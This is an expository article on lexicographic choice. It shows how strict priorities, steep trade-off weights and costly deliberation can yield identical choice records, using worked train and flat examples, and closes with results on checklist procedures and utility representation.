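# Telling strict priorities from the effects of costly deliberation in lexicographic choices

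## Strict priorities, trade-offs and the cost of thinking

Lexicographic choices follow a fixed order of considerations. The option that is better on the first consideration always wins, and later considerations only break ties. The name comes from the dictionary, which orders words by their first letter and uses later letters only when the earlier ones match. Economists and psychologists have studied such choices since the 1950s. Quite different sets of wants can produce the same pattern of choices, and this difficulty now also faces computer scientists who try to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

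A traveller who commutes between two cities has always taken the faster train, and buys the cheaper ticket when two trains take equally long. Travel time and price are attributes, or respects in which the options differ. The traveller may put time strictly above money, so that no saving could make up for a lost minute. Or the traveller may trade time against money, but value time so highly that no fare on this line has ever been low enough to justify a slower train. Or the traveller may care about money a good deal, but not think comparing fares every morning is worth the effort.

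The term "lexicographic choices" describes the pattern, whatever its cause. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, adopted the same convention for answers to travel surveys. They credit Carlsson and Martinsson (2001) with the list of possible causes: lexicographic preferences, steep indifference curves (a very high value placed on one attribute relative to the others), or a strategy for simplifying the task.

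### The explanations in symbols

We can describe each option by a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), one for each attribute, such as minutes saved or money kept, where higher numbers are better. A strict priority ordering ranks x above y if x₁ > y₁. If x₁ = y₁, it compares x₂ with y₂, and so on down the list. Economists usually call this a lexicographic preference, and *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) defines it this way. Under such a preference, no gain on a lower-ranked attribute makes up for a loss on a higher-ranked one, however small the loss.

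A compensatory utility allows a large enough gain on some attributes to make up for a loss on another. The usual form is a weighted sum,

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

with a weight for each attribute. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, use the example of an investor who multiplies a fund's returns by 0.4, subtracts 0.2 times its charges and 0.3 times its lock-in period, and adds 0.05 if the fund follows the market.

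Steep weights are a compensatory utility whose first weight is so large that the other attributes never outweigh it within the range of options observed. Let δ be the smallest non-zero difference on the first attribute and Rⱼ the widest difference on attribute j. The option better on the first attribute then always wins if

w₁δ > w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ.

If the traveller's trains differ by at least five minutes and at most 20 euros, anyone who values time at more than four euros a minute will always choose the faster train. With three or more attributes, the same inequality must also hold at each lower rank for ties to be broken in order. Whether a trade-off is steep enough to look like a strict priority therefore depends on the timetable as much as on the traveller, and adding a much cheaper slow train might end the pattern. Killi and colleagues make this point about surveys, where the compensation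 a respondent would need can exceed the levels on offer.

The remaining explanation keeps the weights moderate and adds a deliberation cost, which is the time, effort or money spent on examining and combining attributes, measured in the same units as utility. Suppose the station board shows travel times for free, while looking up the fares costs c. The faster train saves d minutes, and the slower one saves a sum s that the traveller doesn't know yet. Before looking, the faster train is the better bet. Looking changes the decision only if the saving turns out to outweigh the time, so it is worth

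E[max(w₂s − w₁d, 0)],

where E stands for the average over the fares the traveller expects. If this is below c for every time difference on the line, the traveller never looks and always boards the faster train. When the times tie, d is zero, looking is worth more, and it may now exceed c, in which case the traveller checks fares exactly when times are equal. That gives a perfect lexicographic record from someone who, knowing the fares, would sometimes have taken the slower train.

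A traveller may also care about time and nothing else. Goswami and colleagues call this a dominant preference and note that experimenters have trouble telling it from a lexicographic one. The two differ only when options tie on time, because a traveller with a dominant preference is then indifferent to the fare. Researchers therefore can't tell them apart using choices that include no such ties.

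### Why a strict ordering has no utility function

When quantities are continuous, no function that gives each option a single real number can represent a strict priority ordering, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. A weighted sum therefore cannot reproduce the ordering, however large the first weight. *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) builds on Debreu's argument, which in the simplest case runs as follows. Suppose such a function u exists for two attributes. For every amount r of the first attribute, the option (r, 1) beats (r, 0), so the numbers between u(r, 0) and u(r, 1) form an interval of positive length. If q is larger than r, then (q, 0) beats (r, 1), so the interval for q lies wholly above the interval for r. Every r therefore has its own interval, separate from all the others. Each interval contains a fraction, but there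 are only countably many fractions (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), whereas the possible values of r are uncountable. So u cannot exist. A strict ordering violates the continuity axiom, which requires that if x is strictly better than y, everything close enough to x is better than everything close enough to y. For example, if journey time has strict priority over price, the cheaper of two equally fast trains is better, but cutting a thousandth of a second from the expensive train's journey reverses the ranking, whatever the gap in price.

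A preference that breaks the axiom is still orderly. We can represent it by giving each option a list of utilities instead of a single number and comparing the lists entry by entry. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* extends this representation to choices between gambles.

Debreu's result establishes a real difference between preferences that have a utility function and those that don't, but no finite list of choices can reveal it. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) restates the classical condition that a preference has a utility function if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset, roughly a countable set of benchmark options with one at or between any two that the person ranks strictly. Every finite set of options meets this condition. For example, timetables use whole minutes and fares use whole cents, and on such a grid suitably steep weights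 reproduce a strict ordering exactly.

### Choosing how to choose

Strict priorities and weighted sums are claims about what a person wants, whereas take-the-best is a procedure for choosing. It checks attributes in order of importance and decides on the first one that distinguishes the options. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed it for guessing facts, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who recognises only one of the cities picks that one. A person who recognises both recalls the most reliable cue, such as whether the city has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, the person picks it. Otherwise the person goes on to the next cue, and guesses if the cues run out. In the paper's computer simulations, take-the-best matched or beat multiple regression and other methods that combine all the cues,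 in both speed and accuracy.

In the city comparisons, an answer is accurate if it picks the larger city. Preferences can't be checked against a fact like this, so researchers have to pick a standard, usually the option that a full weighted sum would select. The ranking of cues by reliability also becomes a ranking of attributes by importance.

People might use such a procedure because thinking takes time and effort. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that minds with limited time and computing power cannot carry out the full calculations of classical theory, and that people often take the first option that is good enough. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, measured the effort that different procedures require. Following Johnson and Payne (1985), in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice*, they broke each procedure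 into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counted the steps. They then simulated ten procedures, from the full weighted sum down to random choice. Some shortcuts came close to the accuracy of the full calculation with much less effort, but none did well in every setting. Under time limits, several shortcuts were clearly more accurate than the full calculation, perhaps because it had too many steps left when time ran out. Someone who wants good choices at low effort would therefore have to switch procedures as the task changes.

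Later work puts accuracy and effort on one scale. For a procedure h,

net value of h = E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of using h],

the expected utility of the result minus the expected cost of getting there. Skirzyński and colleagues call this the resource-rationality of h. It depends on the environment and on the mind that has to run the procedure, and the best procedure is the one with the highest net value among those the person can actually carry out.

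*An automatic method for discovering rational heuristics for risky choice* (Lieder, Krueger and Griffiths, 2017) shows how much the best procedure can change while a person's values stay the same. Each problem had seven gambles with four possible outcomes, so there were 28 hidden payoffs, and the model maximised expected winnings minus about three cents for every payoff uncovered. When payoffs ranged from 1 to 25 cents and one outcome was far likelier than the rest, the model used take-the-best in every problem: it uncovered the payoffs for the likeliest outcome, picked the highest and stopped. When payoffs went up to $9.99, it never used take-the-best or any other frugal shortcut and uncovered about 24 of the 28 payoffs. The 200 people who played the same games online also used simple procedures more often when the stakes were low.

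Taken literally, the idea leads to a regress, since weighing accuracy against effort also takes effort. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition*, reviews evidence that people learn from experience which procedure is worth using for which kind of problem, so they don't have to work it out each time. On this account, value guides which shortcut a person settles on, and the person then follows it without adding up the overall value of any option. A weighted sum may therefore explain why a commuter got into the habit of ignoring fares, even though the commuter doesn't compute one when choosing.

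The more serious worry, I'd guess for most readers, is that nobody observes the deliberation cost directly.

Lieder and colleagues chose their cost of three cents to roughly match the number of payoffs people uncovered. An analyst who can set the cost freely can make almost any neglect of an attribute look sensible, so the explanation needs a cost that has been measured separately or deliberately varied. The problem remains even when the shortcut is derived from theory. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) derives a rule that checks cues in order of reliability and stops once the next one would add less than it costs. The rule has the same form as take-the-best but can stop at a different point, because take-the-best stops at the first cue that distinguishes the options, whatever the next one would cost.

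### What the choices identify

A quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, and partially identified when they only narrow it to a set. Suppose the traveller turns down a train that is ten minutes slower and eight euros cheaper. If the traveller knew both fares and has a weighted-sum utility, a minute is worth at least 80 cents to them. The largest saving per minute they have refused sets the lower bound. If they have always chosen the faster train, there is no upper bound, so the value of time is only partially identified. Without the assumption that the traveller knew the fares, there is no lower bound either.

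Real records of choices also contain mistakes. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) models take-the-best with random noise in the response and a small probability of a pure guess. If a model allows for such mistakes, a single morning on the slow train is only weak evidence against it.

Which procedure the traveller used, what the traveller values and what the traveller will choose next are separate questions, and answering one can leave the others open. If a camera shows that the traveller looks at the fares only when the times tie, that is good evidence for take-the-best. But it leaves open what the traveller values, because a traveller with strict priorities would also have no reason to look at the fares unless the times tied, and neither would one with steep weights who knows the usual range of prices. Predicting the next choice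 is easier. As long as the trains, the fares and the effort of comparing them stay much the same, "the faster one" is an excellent forecast under every explanation.

The question about values becomes pressing when someone else does the choosing, such as an assistant who can compare every fare without effort or expense to the traveller. If the traveller has strict priorities, the assistant should keep buying the fastest ticket. If the traveller bought the fastest ticket only to avoid the effort of comparing fares, copying that habit wastes money, perhaps 40 euros to arrive one minute sooner. The assistant could equally make the opposite mistake and choose a slower, cheaper ticket for a traveller who would not give up those minutes at any price. Killi and colleagues make the same distinction for surveys, where simplified answers may misrepresent a person's preferences but still represent the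 choices that person actually makes. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, tried building the distinction into a learning system, using a model of take-the-best to account for biased feedback about preferences. Their task was a simulation, so we don't know how well this would work with real users.

Machine-learning researchers describe the problem in terms of a reward, a numerical function representing what an agent wants, and a planner, which maps the reward to behaviour and contains all of the agent's rationality, limits and biases. A planner and a reward that together produce the observed behaviour are called a decomposition of it. The traveller's record can be decomposed into strict priorities with flawless planning, or into moderate weights with a habit of skipping the fares. Choosing between these requires a normative assumption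 about what counts as a goal and what counts as an error, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Even skipping the fares could be either, since the traveller may want to avoid doing arithmetic in the morning.

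## Two deciders who make the same choices

A made-up example shows how exactly strict priorities and costly deliberation can match. Someone has to choose between two flats, and three yes-or-no attributes matter: whether the flat is within walking distance of work (attribute 1), has a balcony (attribute 2) and has a lift (attribute 3). Each flat has each attribute with probability one half, independently of everything else. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, (1,0,0) is a flat near work with neither balcony nor lift.

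Decider A has a strict priority ordering, with attribute 1 first, then 2, then 3. Decider B has a compensatory utility with weights 4, 3 and 2 on those attributes. B doesn't know at the outset what either flat offers, and incurs a deliberation cost of c to compare the two flats on one attribute, perhaps by ringing both landlords. Decider C has weights 4, 2 and 1 and no deliberation cost.

| Flat | A's ranking | Utility to B | Utility to C |
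| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1,1) | 1st | 9 | 7 |
| (1,1,0) | 2nd | 7 | 6 |
| (1,0,1) | 3rd | 6 | 5 |
| (1,0,0) | 4th | 4 | 4 |
| (0,1,1) | 5th | 5 | 3 |
| (0,1,0) | 6th | 3 | 2 |
| (0,0,1) | 7th | 2 | 1 |
| (0,0,0) | 8th | 0 | 0 |

The eight possible flats form 28 pairs. If deliberation were free for B as well, A and B would disagree about only one pair, (1,0,0) against (0,1,1). A takes the first flat because it is near work, but B would take the second, which B values at 5 compared with 4 for the first.

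### Why a single pair matters so much

Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, consider a hiring committee whose members agree on which attributes matter most but not on the exact weights. Sometimes the order of the weights is enough to settle the choice. To see when, let D₁ be the difference between options x and y on attribute 1, D₂ the sum of the differences on the first two attributes, and D₃ the sum over all three. The difference in utility is then

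u(x) − u(y) = (w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + w₃D₃.

If the weights get smaller down the list, both brackets are positive. So if none of the three running totals is negative, x is at least as good as y whatever the weights are. If any running total is negative, some set of decreasing weights makes y better. This relation is called cumulative dominance.

In 27 of the 28 pairs of flats, one flat cumulatively dominates the other. The exception is (1,0,0) against (0,1,1), where the running totals of the differences are 1, 0 and −1, and the difference in utility is w₁ − w₂ − w₃. Baucells Alibés and colleagues use this pair to show that the order of the weights alone doesn't always determine the choice. Anyone who ranks the three attributes in this order and has no deliberation cost will make the same 27 choices, whether their weights are 4, 3 and 2 or 100, 2 and 1. An observer can therefore learn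 only the order of the weights from those choices. Any further information about trade-offs has to come from the remaining pair, where a modest deliberation cost is enough to change B's choice.

### B's search, step by step

B has to decide how much to find out before choosing. Skirzyński and colleagues treat problems like this as a decision process in which the states are beliefs and the actions are computations, plus one action that ends deliberation. B's problem is small enough to solve by hand, working backwards from the last comparison.

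With no information, B can only toss a coin, and so picks the better flat half the time. Knowing which flat is better therefore gains B, on average, half the difference in utility between them. On each attribute, the two flats tie with probability 1/2, and each is ahead with probability 1/4.

Suppose B has compared attribute 1 and found a difference, so that one flat leads by 4. The other flat can overtake it only by winning on both remaining attributes, which would put it 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 ahead. The probability of that is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. To find out, B pays c to compare attribute 2, and pays c again for attribute 3 only if the trailing flat wins on attribute 2, which happens a quarter of the time. Looking further is therefore worth

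1/16 − 1.25c,

which is negative once c exceeds 0.05. Above that cost B stops and takes the flat near work.

If attribute 1 ties, looking further is worth much more, because B would otherwise toss a coin. If attribute 2 ties as well, the flats still differ on the lift half the time, and picking the one with the lift gains 1 over a coin toss, so comparing attribute 3 is worth 0.5 − c. By the same reasoning, comparing attribute 2 is worth at least 0.75 − c. Once the flats differ on the balcony, the lift can't reverse the result, because the lift is worth 2 and the balcony 3. So as long as c is below 0.5, B compares the attributes in order until the flats differ.

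For c between 0.05 and 0.5, the average gain over tossing a coin is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 1.5 + ⅛ × 1 − (1 + ½ + ¼)c = 1.5 − 1.75c.

This assumes that B starts with attribute 1. If B instead starts with attribute 2, the balcony, and c is below 0.25, a difference there isn't enough to stop on. B also compares attribute 1, and then attribute 3 if the first two favour different flats. This always finds the better flat and yields 1.53125 − 2.375c. Starting with attribute 1 yields the same amount at c = 0.05 and more above that. If c is between 0.25 and 0.5, a B who starts with the balcony stops at any difference there and gets 1.375 − 1.75c, an eighth of a unit less than by starting with attribute 1. Starting with the lift is worse than either throughout the range.

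B therefore compares the flats on attribute 1 first, stops at the first attribute on which they differ, and chooses the flat that is better on that attribute. Attribute 1 decides 16 of the 28 pairs, attribute 2 decides 8 and attribute 3 decides 4. B makes the same choice as A in all 28.

| Cost of one comparison | B's best search | Agreement with A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.05 | looks beyond a difference on attribute 1 | 27 pairs |
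| 0.05 to 0.5 | stops at the first difference | all 28 pairs |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | never compares attribute 3 | 24 pairs, coin toss on 4 |
| 0.75 to 1 | compares only attribute 1 | 16 pairs, coin toss on 12 |
| above 1 | compares nothing | coin toss on all 28 |

B isn't making a mistake in the second row. At c = 0.1, checking everything that could matter would improve B's choices by about 0.03 units on average and cost about 0.06 units in extra comparisons.

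In that row, B also searches exactly as take-the-best does. In the other rows, their searches differ. When the cost is low, B keeps searching after the first difference, and when the cost is high, B may stop before finding one. The stopping rule in *Free Energy Heuristics* can also differ from take-the-best.

### People who pay for information

*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 2,368 people faced a problem close to B's. They played a larger version of the gambling game from Lieder and colleagues, paying a fixed fee for each payoff they uncovered. Across fifty conditions, the researchers varied the fee, the stakes and how much likelier some outcomes were than others, and they computed an approximately optimal search for each condition. These searches again ranged from take-the-best to near-complete inspection.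 People used take-the-best more often when one outcome was much likelier than the rest, as the calculation predicted.

People also collected too little information given the fee. I suspect clicking and remembering took some effort on top of that. If B were like them, B might stop at attribute 1 even when the posted price of a comparison was a little below 0.05. An observer who knew only that price would expect B to look further.

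B's shortcut also loses very little value. B makes an average of 1.75 of the 3 possible comparisons and ends up with a flat worth 6 units before deducting anything for the comparisons, compared with 6.03 under perfect knowledge, so an observer couldn't easily tell from B's results that B was skipping any. Similarly, Lieder and colleagues' model uncovered an average of 4.3 of 28 payoffs in low-stakes games and collected 87% of the best attainable payoff.

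A flat price per comparison is a simplification, though. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that take-the-best can be slower to carry out than tallying, which just counts the attributes in each option's favour, even though take-the-best uses less information. Concentrating on one attribute and ignoring the others takes attention. When the researchers changed the display so that the relevant attribute was easier to find, take-the-best became the faster of the two. This matters for B because tallying picks (0,1,1) over (1,0,0), two attributes against one. If both flats were laid out in full and counting were the easy thing to do, time pressure could push B away from A's choices. (Tallying would also leave six of the 28 pairs tied.)

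### Steep weights, and weights that are almost equal

C agrees with A on all 28 pairs without any deliberation cost because C's weights are steep. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek gives the condition for yes-or-no attributes: each weight must be larger than the sum of all later ones. C's weights meet this condition, since 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1, but B's don't, since 4 is less than 3 + 2.

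Weights as steep as C's seem fairly uncommon, at least when the task is to predict facts. Şimşek fitted weighted sums to 51 datasets on subjects from biology to sports, and in the yes-or-no versions only 17% of the fitted models had such weights, averaged over datasets. Even so, the first attribute that differed gave the same answer as the full weighted sum for 96% of pairs in the median dataset. B's figure with free deliberation is also 96% (27 out of 28). These models predict outcomes, so they can't show how steep people's preferences are. But they suggest that a nearly perfect lexicographic record is weak evidence for steep weights, let alone for strict priorities.

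The calculation for B works with letters in place of numbers. Someone with weights w₁ > w₂ > w₃ who examines the attributes in that order will match A on every pair if

(w₂ + w₃ − w₁)/20 < c < w₃/4.

For B this gives a range from 0.05 to 0.5. For C the left-hand side is negative, so any cost from zero to 0.25 works. Even someone who cares about the three attributes almost equally, with weights of, say, 1.02, 1.01 and 1, matches A perfectly if a comparison costs between about 0.05 and 0.25. The 28 choices therefore fit both a decider who would never trade the walk to work for anything and one who barely ranks it above a lift.

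The choices identify the order of the weights, but only partially identify the weights themselves and the cost. Even an observer who knew that the weights were 4, 3 and 2 could narrow the cost only to a tenfold range. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) addresses the same problem for consumers who inspect products before buying. It works out which search patterns are possible, then uses this to derive the full set of search costs and preferences consistent with an observed pattern. Earlier studies could often give single estimates because they assumed that inspecting a product reveals everything about it.

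### What the match depends on

The argument extends beyond flats and these particular weights. Suppose a decider with a compensatory utility examines attributes in order of importance. The expected benefit of looking further exceeds the cost if the options tie on every attribute examined so far, and falls below it otherwise. The decider's choice then depends only on the first attribute that differs, as does the choice of someone with strict priorities. An observer who sees only final choices gets the same record from both, even after watching them choose from each pair of options a thousand times.

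The order in which B examines the attributes can change whether B's record looks like A's, even when B's wants stay the same. Suppose the advertisements show balconies and lifts for free, and B has to pay only to find out which flat is nearer to work. B then sees that (0,1,1) leads (1,0,0) by 5, knows that attribute 1 can't make up the gap, and takes (0,1,1) without a phone call. If c were 0.3, B would also take (0,1,0) over (1,0,0), because a one-in-four chance of gaining 1 isn't worth 0.3.

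The expected benefit of looking further depends on which flats are on the market. The figure of 1/16 applies when attributes are independent. Baucells Alibés and colleagues also modelled options whose attributes tend to be good or bad together, and found that cumulative dominance became more common, which makes the disputed pair rarer and B's shortcut safer. The opposite pattern is also plausible, since a flat far from work may stay on the market because it has other merits. Suppose that when two flats differ on attribute 1, half the time the distant one has both a balcony and a lift and the nearer one has neither, and otherwise they tie on both. Comparing balconies would then be worth 1/2 − c, so B would look beyond attribute 1 whenever c is below 0.5.

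Despite this match, preferences can sometimes be learned from choices alone even when people are poorly informed. Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2026) state conditions for this in *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models*. Their example is a shopper who sees laptop prices on a results page but has to open each product page to learn the shipping speed. Standard estimates may make it look as if shoppers hardly care about shipping speed when they haven't looked at it. The central assumption is that anyone who opens one laptop's page also opens the page of every laptop that looked more promising beforehand. Shoppers who examine the laptop with the fastest shipping therefore always buy what is best for them overall. Only these shoppers respond to that laptop's shipping speed, so any change in its sales when its shipping speed changes comes from people who choose as if fully informed, and their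 choices can be used to estimate what the attributes are worth.

The method worked in a laboratory experiment on e-books with hidden discounts. In data from the travel site Expedia, it correctly identified hotel location as the attribute missing from the search results. However, the method only works if some people look. If every B has a cost between 0.05 and 0.5, nobody compares balconies when the flats differ on distance, so demand doesn't respond to balconies in those pairs. If a few Bs had costs below 0.05, they would take (0,1,1) over (1,0,0), and an observer would see a split. Even then, the people taking (1,0,0) could be either As, or Bs who hadn't looked. Abaluck and colleagues avoid this problem because their main argument assumes that everyone gives the attributes the same weights. That may be reasonable for shipping speed, but in this example it rules out the possibility that some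 people have strict priorities and others don't.

### What a misreading costs

Suppose a helper chooses a flat for someone and can look up everything about every flat without effort. The helper has seen that person's 28 choices and has to guess whether the person is A or B.

If the person is B and the helper treats them as A, the helper chooses wrongly on one pair, taking (1,0,0) when B would prefer (0,1,1), and B loses 1 unit. With randomly drawn flats, that pair comes up once in 32 decisions, so the average loss is about 0.03 units per decision. B is still better off than without the helper, because B avoids losing 1.75c, which is at least 0.0875 units, to the search.

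If the person is A and the helper treats them as B, the helper makes the opposite mistake on the same pair. The helper chooses (0,1,1) and gives up what A puts above everything else. Since A accepts no compensation for that loss, it can't be measured in B's units and compared with the other mistake.

A similar imbalance exists among people with ordinary weights. Baucells Alibés and colleagues scale the weights to add up to 1. On this scale, someone who wrongly takes (1,0,0) loses at most 1/3, and only when all three weights are equal. B loses 1/9. Someone who wrongly takes (0,1,1) can lose almost 1, if nearly all the weight is on the first attribute. Suppose the helper can't tell whether the person is B or someone with weights that lopsided. If a unit on this scale counts the same for both people, the helper should take (1,0,0) unless the probability that the person is B is above about 90%.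 Treating the units as equal is a substantial assumption, and the choices give no evidence for it.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a helper of this kind, an AI assistant that learns a person's utility from their choices. They prove that if the person is fully rational, the assistant will always be willing to leave the decision to them. If the person is rational only within the limits of their abilities, as B is, the assistant stays under their control only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what they want, rather than relying on a single best guess. In the flat example, a helper who fitted weights of 4, 2 and 1 to B's record would match all 28 choices and have no warning that anything was wrong.

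Benavoli and colleagues also argue that some instructions, such as an order to shut down, should take strict priority over everything else the assistant does, and that representing this requires lexicographic utilities. For the eight flats, lexicographic utilities are unnecessary, because a helper who mistakes A for C never chooses wrongly. The mistake can matter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose that planned tram stops would bring two distant flats within easy reach of work. One flat has a 50% chance of getting its stop but no other benefits. The other has a 40% chance and comes with a balcony and a lift. C values the first at 2 and the second at 4.6, so C takes the second. If A's strict priority extends to chances, A takes the first.

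The helper can describe both flats in the disputed pair in full and ask for a choice. B has nothing left to look up, so B picks the flat with the balcony and the lift, while A and C still pick the flat near work.

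## Choosing by checklist: a lexicographic procedure that maximises a utility

Deciders A and B both choose between two flats by the first attribute on which the flats differ. Psychologists and marketing researchers often describe choices this way, and contrast such step-by-step elimination with weighing all the attributes together. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions*, asked what preferences someone who works down an ordered list can have. They proved that anyone who reaches every decision this way in finitely many steps maximises a utility, and that almost anyone who maximises a utility could make the same choices by working down such a list.

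### How a checklist works

A checklist is an ordered list of properties, and a property is any set of options, such as all trains that take under an hour. The person starts with the whole menu and goes down the list. At each property they drop every option that lacks it, unless none of the remaining options has it, in which case they drop nothing and move on. If S is the menu, Pᵢ the i-th property and Mᵢ the set of options left after step i, then M₀ = S and

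Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ ∩ Pᵢ if this set isn't empty, and Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose a traveller has a checklist of four properties and four trains to choose from.

| Train | Time and fare | 1. Under 60 min | 2. Under €30 | 3. Under 50 min | 4. Under €20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8:00 | 45 min, €40 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 8:10 | 55 min, €25 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 8:20 | 58 min, €18 | yes | yes | no | yes |
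| 8:30 | 70 min, €10 | no | yes | no | yes |

Property 1 removes the 8:30 and property 2 removes the 8:00. Neither of the remaining trains takes under 50 minutes, so property 3 changes nothing. Property 4 removes the 8:10, and the traveller boards the 8:20.

The model can also handle deal-breakers. Mandler and colleagues add "buy nothing" to the menu and count it as having every property that a buyer insists on. If a car buyer insists on a manual gearbox and a price under $30,000, and no car on the lot has both, only "buy nothing" remains.

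The theorems apply only if the properties stay the same from menu to menu. They don't cover someone who begins with "on the top shelf", who could choose different cameras in two shops that stock the same ones. They also don't cover people who eliminate options by comparing them with each other, whose choices can be very far from maximising any utility.

### From checklists to preferences and back

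Choices maximise a preference relation if the person always picks the highest-ranked options on the menu, under a ranking that is complete (it compares any two options) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). Choices have an extended checklist if and only if they maximise a preference relation (Theorem 1). An extended checklist may be infinite, even too long to number 1, 2, 3 and so on, as long as every collection of its properties has a first member.

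We can turn a checklist into a preference by writing each option as a string of yeses and noes, as in the table, and ranking the strings like words in a dictionary, with yes before no. This ranking is complete and transitive. The checklist never drops the top-ranked option on the menu, because it would have to reach a property that the top option lacks and another surviving option has. Since surviving options agree on every earlier property, that other option would rank above the top one, which is impossible. The checklist drops every lower-ranked option no later than the first property where it differs from the top one.

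A preference can be turned into a checklist by using the property "at least as good as x" for every option x. The best option on a menu has every property that any other option on the menu has, so it always survives. Any worse option lacks the property "at least as good as the best one" and is eliminated when the checklist reaches it. If a person distinguishes too many levels of preference to number, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that a suitable order for the properties exists but doesn't describe one, so nobody could follow the resulting list.

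Mandler and colleagues therefore concentrate on standard checklists, whose properties can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on and which settle every menu after finitely many steps. Theorem 2 says that anyone with a standard checklist maximises a utility function. The proof writes the function down:

u(x) = p₁(x)/3 + p₂(x)/9 + p₃(x)/27 + …,

where pᵢ(x) is 1 if x has property i and 0 if it doesn't. All the terms after the i-th add up to at most half of 1/3ⁱ, so later properties can never make up for an earlier one. Powers of two would be enough for a finite list. On an infinite list they could produce a false tie, because 1/2 equals 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on.

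When their weights are multiplied by 81, the four properties in the table are worth 27, 9, 3 and 1 points. The 8:20 scores 37, the 8:10 scores 36, the 8:00 scores 30 and the 8:30 scores 10. The weights are steep, but the traveller makes ordinary trade-offs between time and money. Taking the 8:20 instead of the 8:00 adds 13 minutes and saves 22 euros, which the traveller accepts. Taking the 8:30 instead of the 8:20 would add another 12 minutes and save 8 euros, which the traveller turns down. Someone who watched this traveller check the properties one by one would see a strictly lexicographic procedure, but that would not be evidence that the traveller refuses to trade time for money.

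### Twenty properties for a million levels

Even someone with fine-grained tastes can use a short checklist, because it doesn't need a separate property for each level of preference. Theorem 3 shows that the shortest checklist for n levels has k properties, where k is the smallest whole number with 2ᵏ ≥ n. Twenty properties can therefore separate a million levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

The construction is a binary search. With eight levels, numbered from 8 (best) to 1, the properties are

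P₁ = {8, 7, 6, 5}, P₂ = {8, 7, 4, 3}, P₃ = {8, 6, 4, 2}.

P₁ separates the top half from the bottom half, P₂ splits each half in two, and P₃ splits each quarter in two. On a menu with levels 6, 5 and 3, P₁ removes level 3, P₂ removes nothing, and P₃ removes level 5, leaving level 6. The checklist needs at least three properties, because two give only four strings of yes and no, so some levels would share a string and the checklist couldn't distinguish them.

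A's ranking of the eight flats is an example, with "near work", "has a balcony" and "has a lift" as the three properties. B's ranking under free deliberation also has eight levels, so it too has a checklist of three properties, even though B would give up the walk to work for a balcony and a lift. B's first property is "has at least two of the three attributes". The second holds only for the flats (1,1,1), (1,1,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), and the third is just as awkward to describe.

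The result is limited as an account of how people think, because the theorem allows any set of options to count as a property, including sets that already have the trade-off built in. Mandler and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use. Their example is a rule for prescribing an antibiotic to children with pneumonia: don't prescribe if the fever has lasted less than two days, otherwise don't prescribe if the child is under three, otherwise prescribe. One complicated property could replace all three steps, but a doctor would surely rather remember the three steps.

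### Why a usable checklist rules out strict priorities

Debreu showed that a strict priority ordering over continuous quantities has no utility function. Everyone with a standard checklist has a utility function, so they cannot have strict priorities over continuous goods, even though the checklist procedure never lets a later property override an earlier one.

A single yes-or-no property can check only one threshold. Suppose time has strict priority over price, and both vary continuously. For even a tiny time difference to override any price difference, the list must include infinitely many time thresholds, at every level of fineness, before it mentions price. A traveller comparing two equally fast trains would find no difference at any of these thresholds, and so would never reach the fares. Mandler calls such a task infeasible in his later paper, for the same reason.

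If the traveller puts price thresholds anywhere in a numbered list, infinitely many finer time thresholds must come after them, so price overrides some small time differences. In the table, "under €30" comes before "under 50 minutes", which is why the 8:00 loses. A traveller with an ordinary utility over time and money can use such a list for any finite menu. With an infinite menu, the list may never narrow the options to one, but it gets as close as the traveller likes.

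### Weights that reproduce a strict ordering

On discrete attributes, such as whole minutes and whole cents, steep enough weights do reproduce a strict ordering. With dₖ for the smallest non-zero difference on attribute k and Rⱼ for the widest difference on attribute j, the inequality for steep weights has to hold at every rank k:

wₖdₖ > wₖ₊₁Rₖ₊₁ + … + wₙRₙ.

The condition is also necessary if every combination of levels is available. Some pair of options then has one option better by only dₖ on attribute k and worse by the full range on every attribute below it, and the weighted sum must rank that pair correctly too. For yes-or-no attributes, the condition is that each weight exceeds the sum of those below it, as Decider C's weights do.

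When attributes have more levels, the weights can be chosen in the same way as for units of time. People can compare two durations by looking at days first, then hours, then minutes, or they can convert both to minutes, with a weight of 1,440 for a day and 60 for an hour. The two methods always agree because 23 hours and 59 minutes is less than a day. In general, each attribute's weight is the product of the numbers of levels of all the attributes ranked below it.

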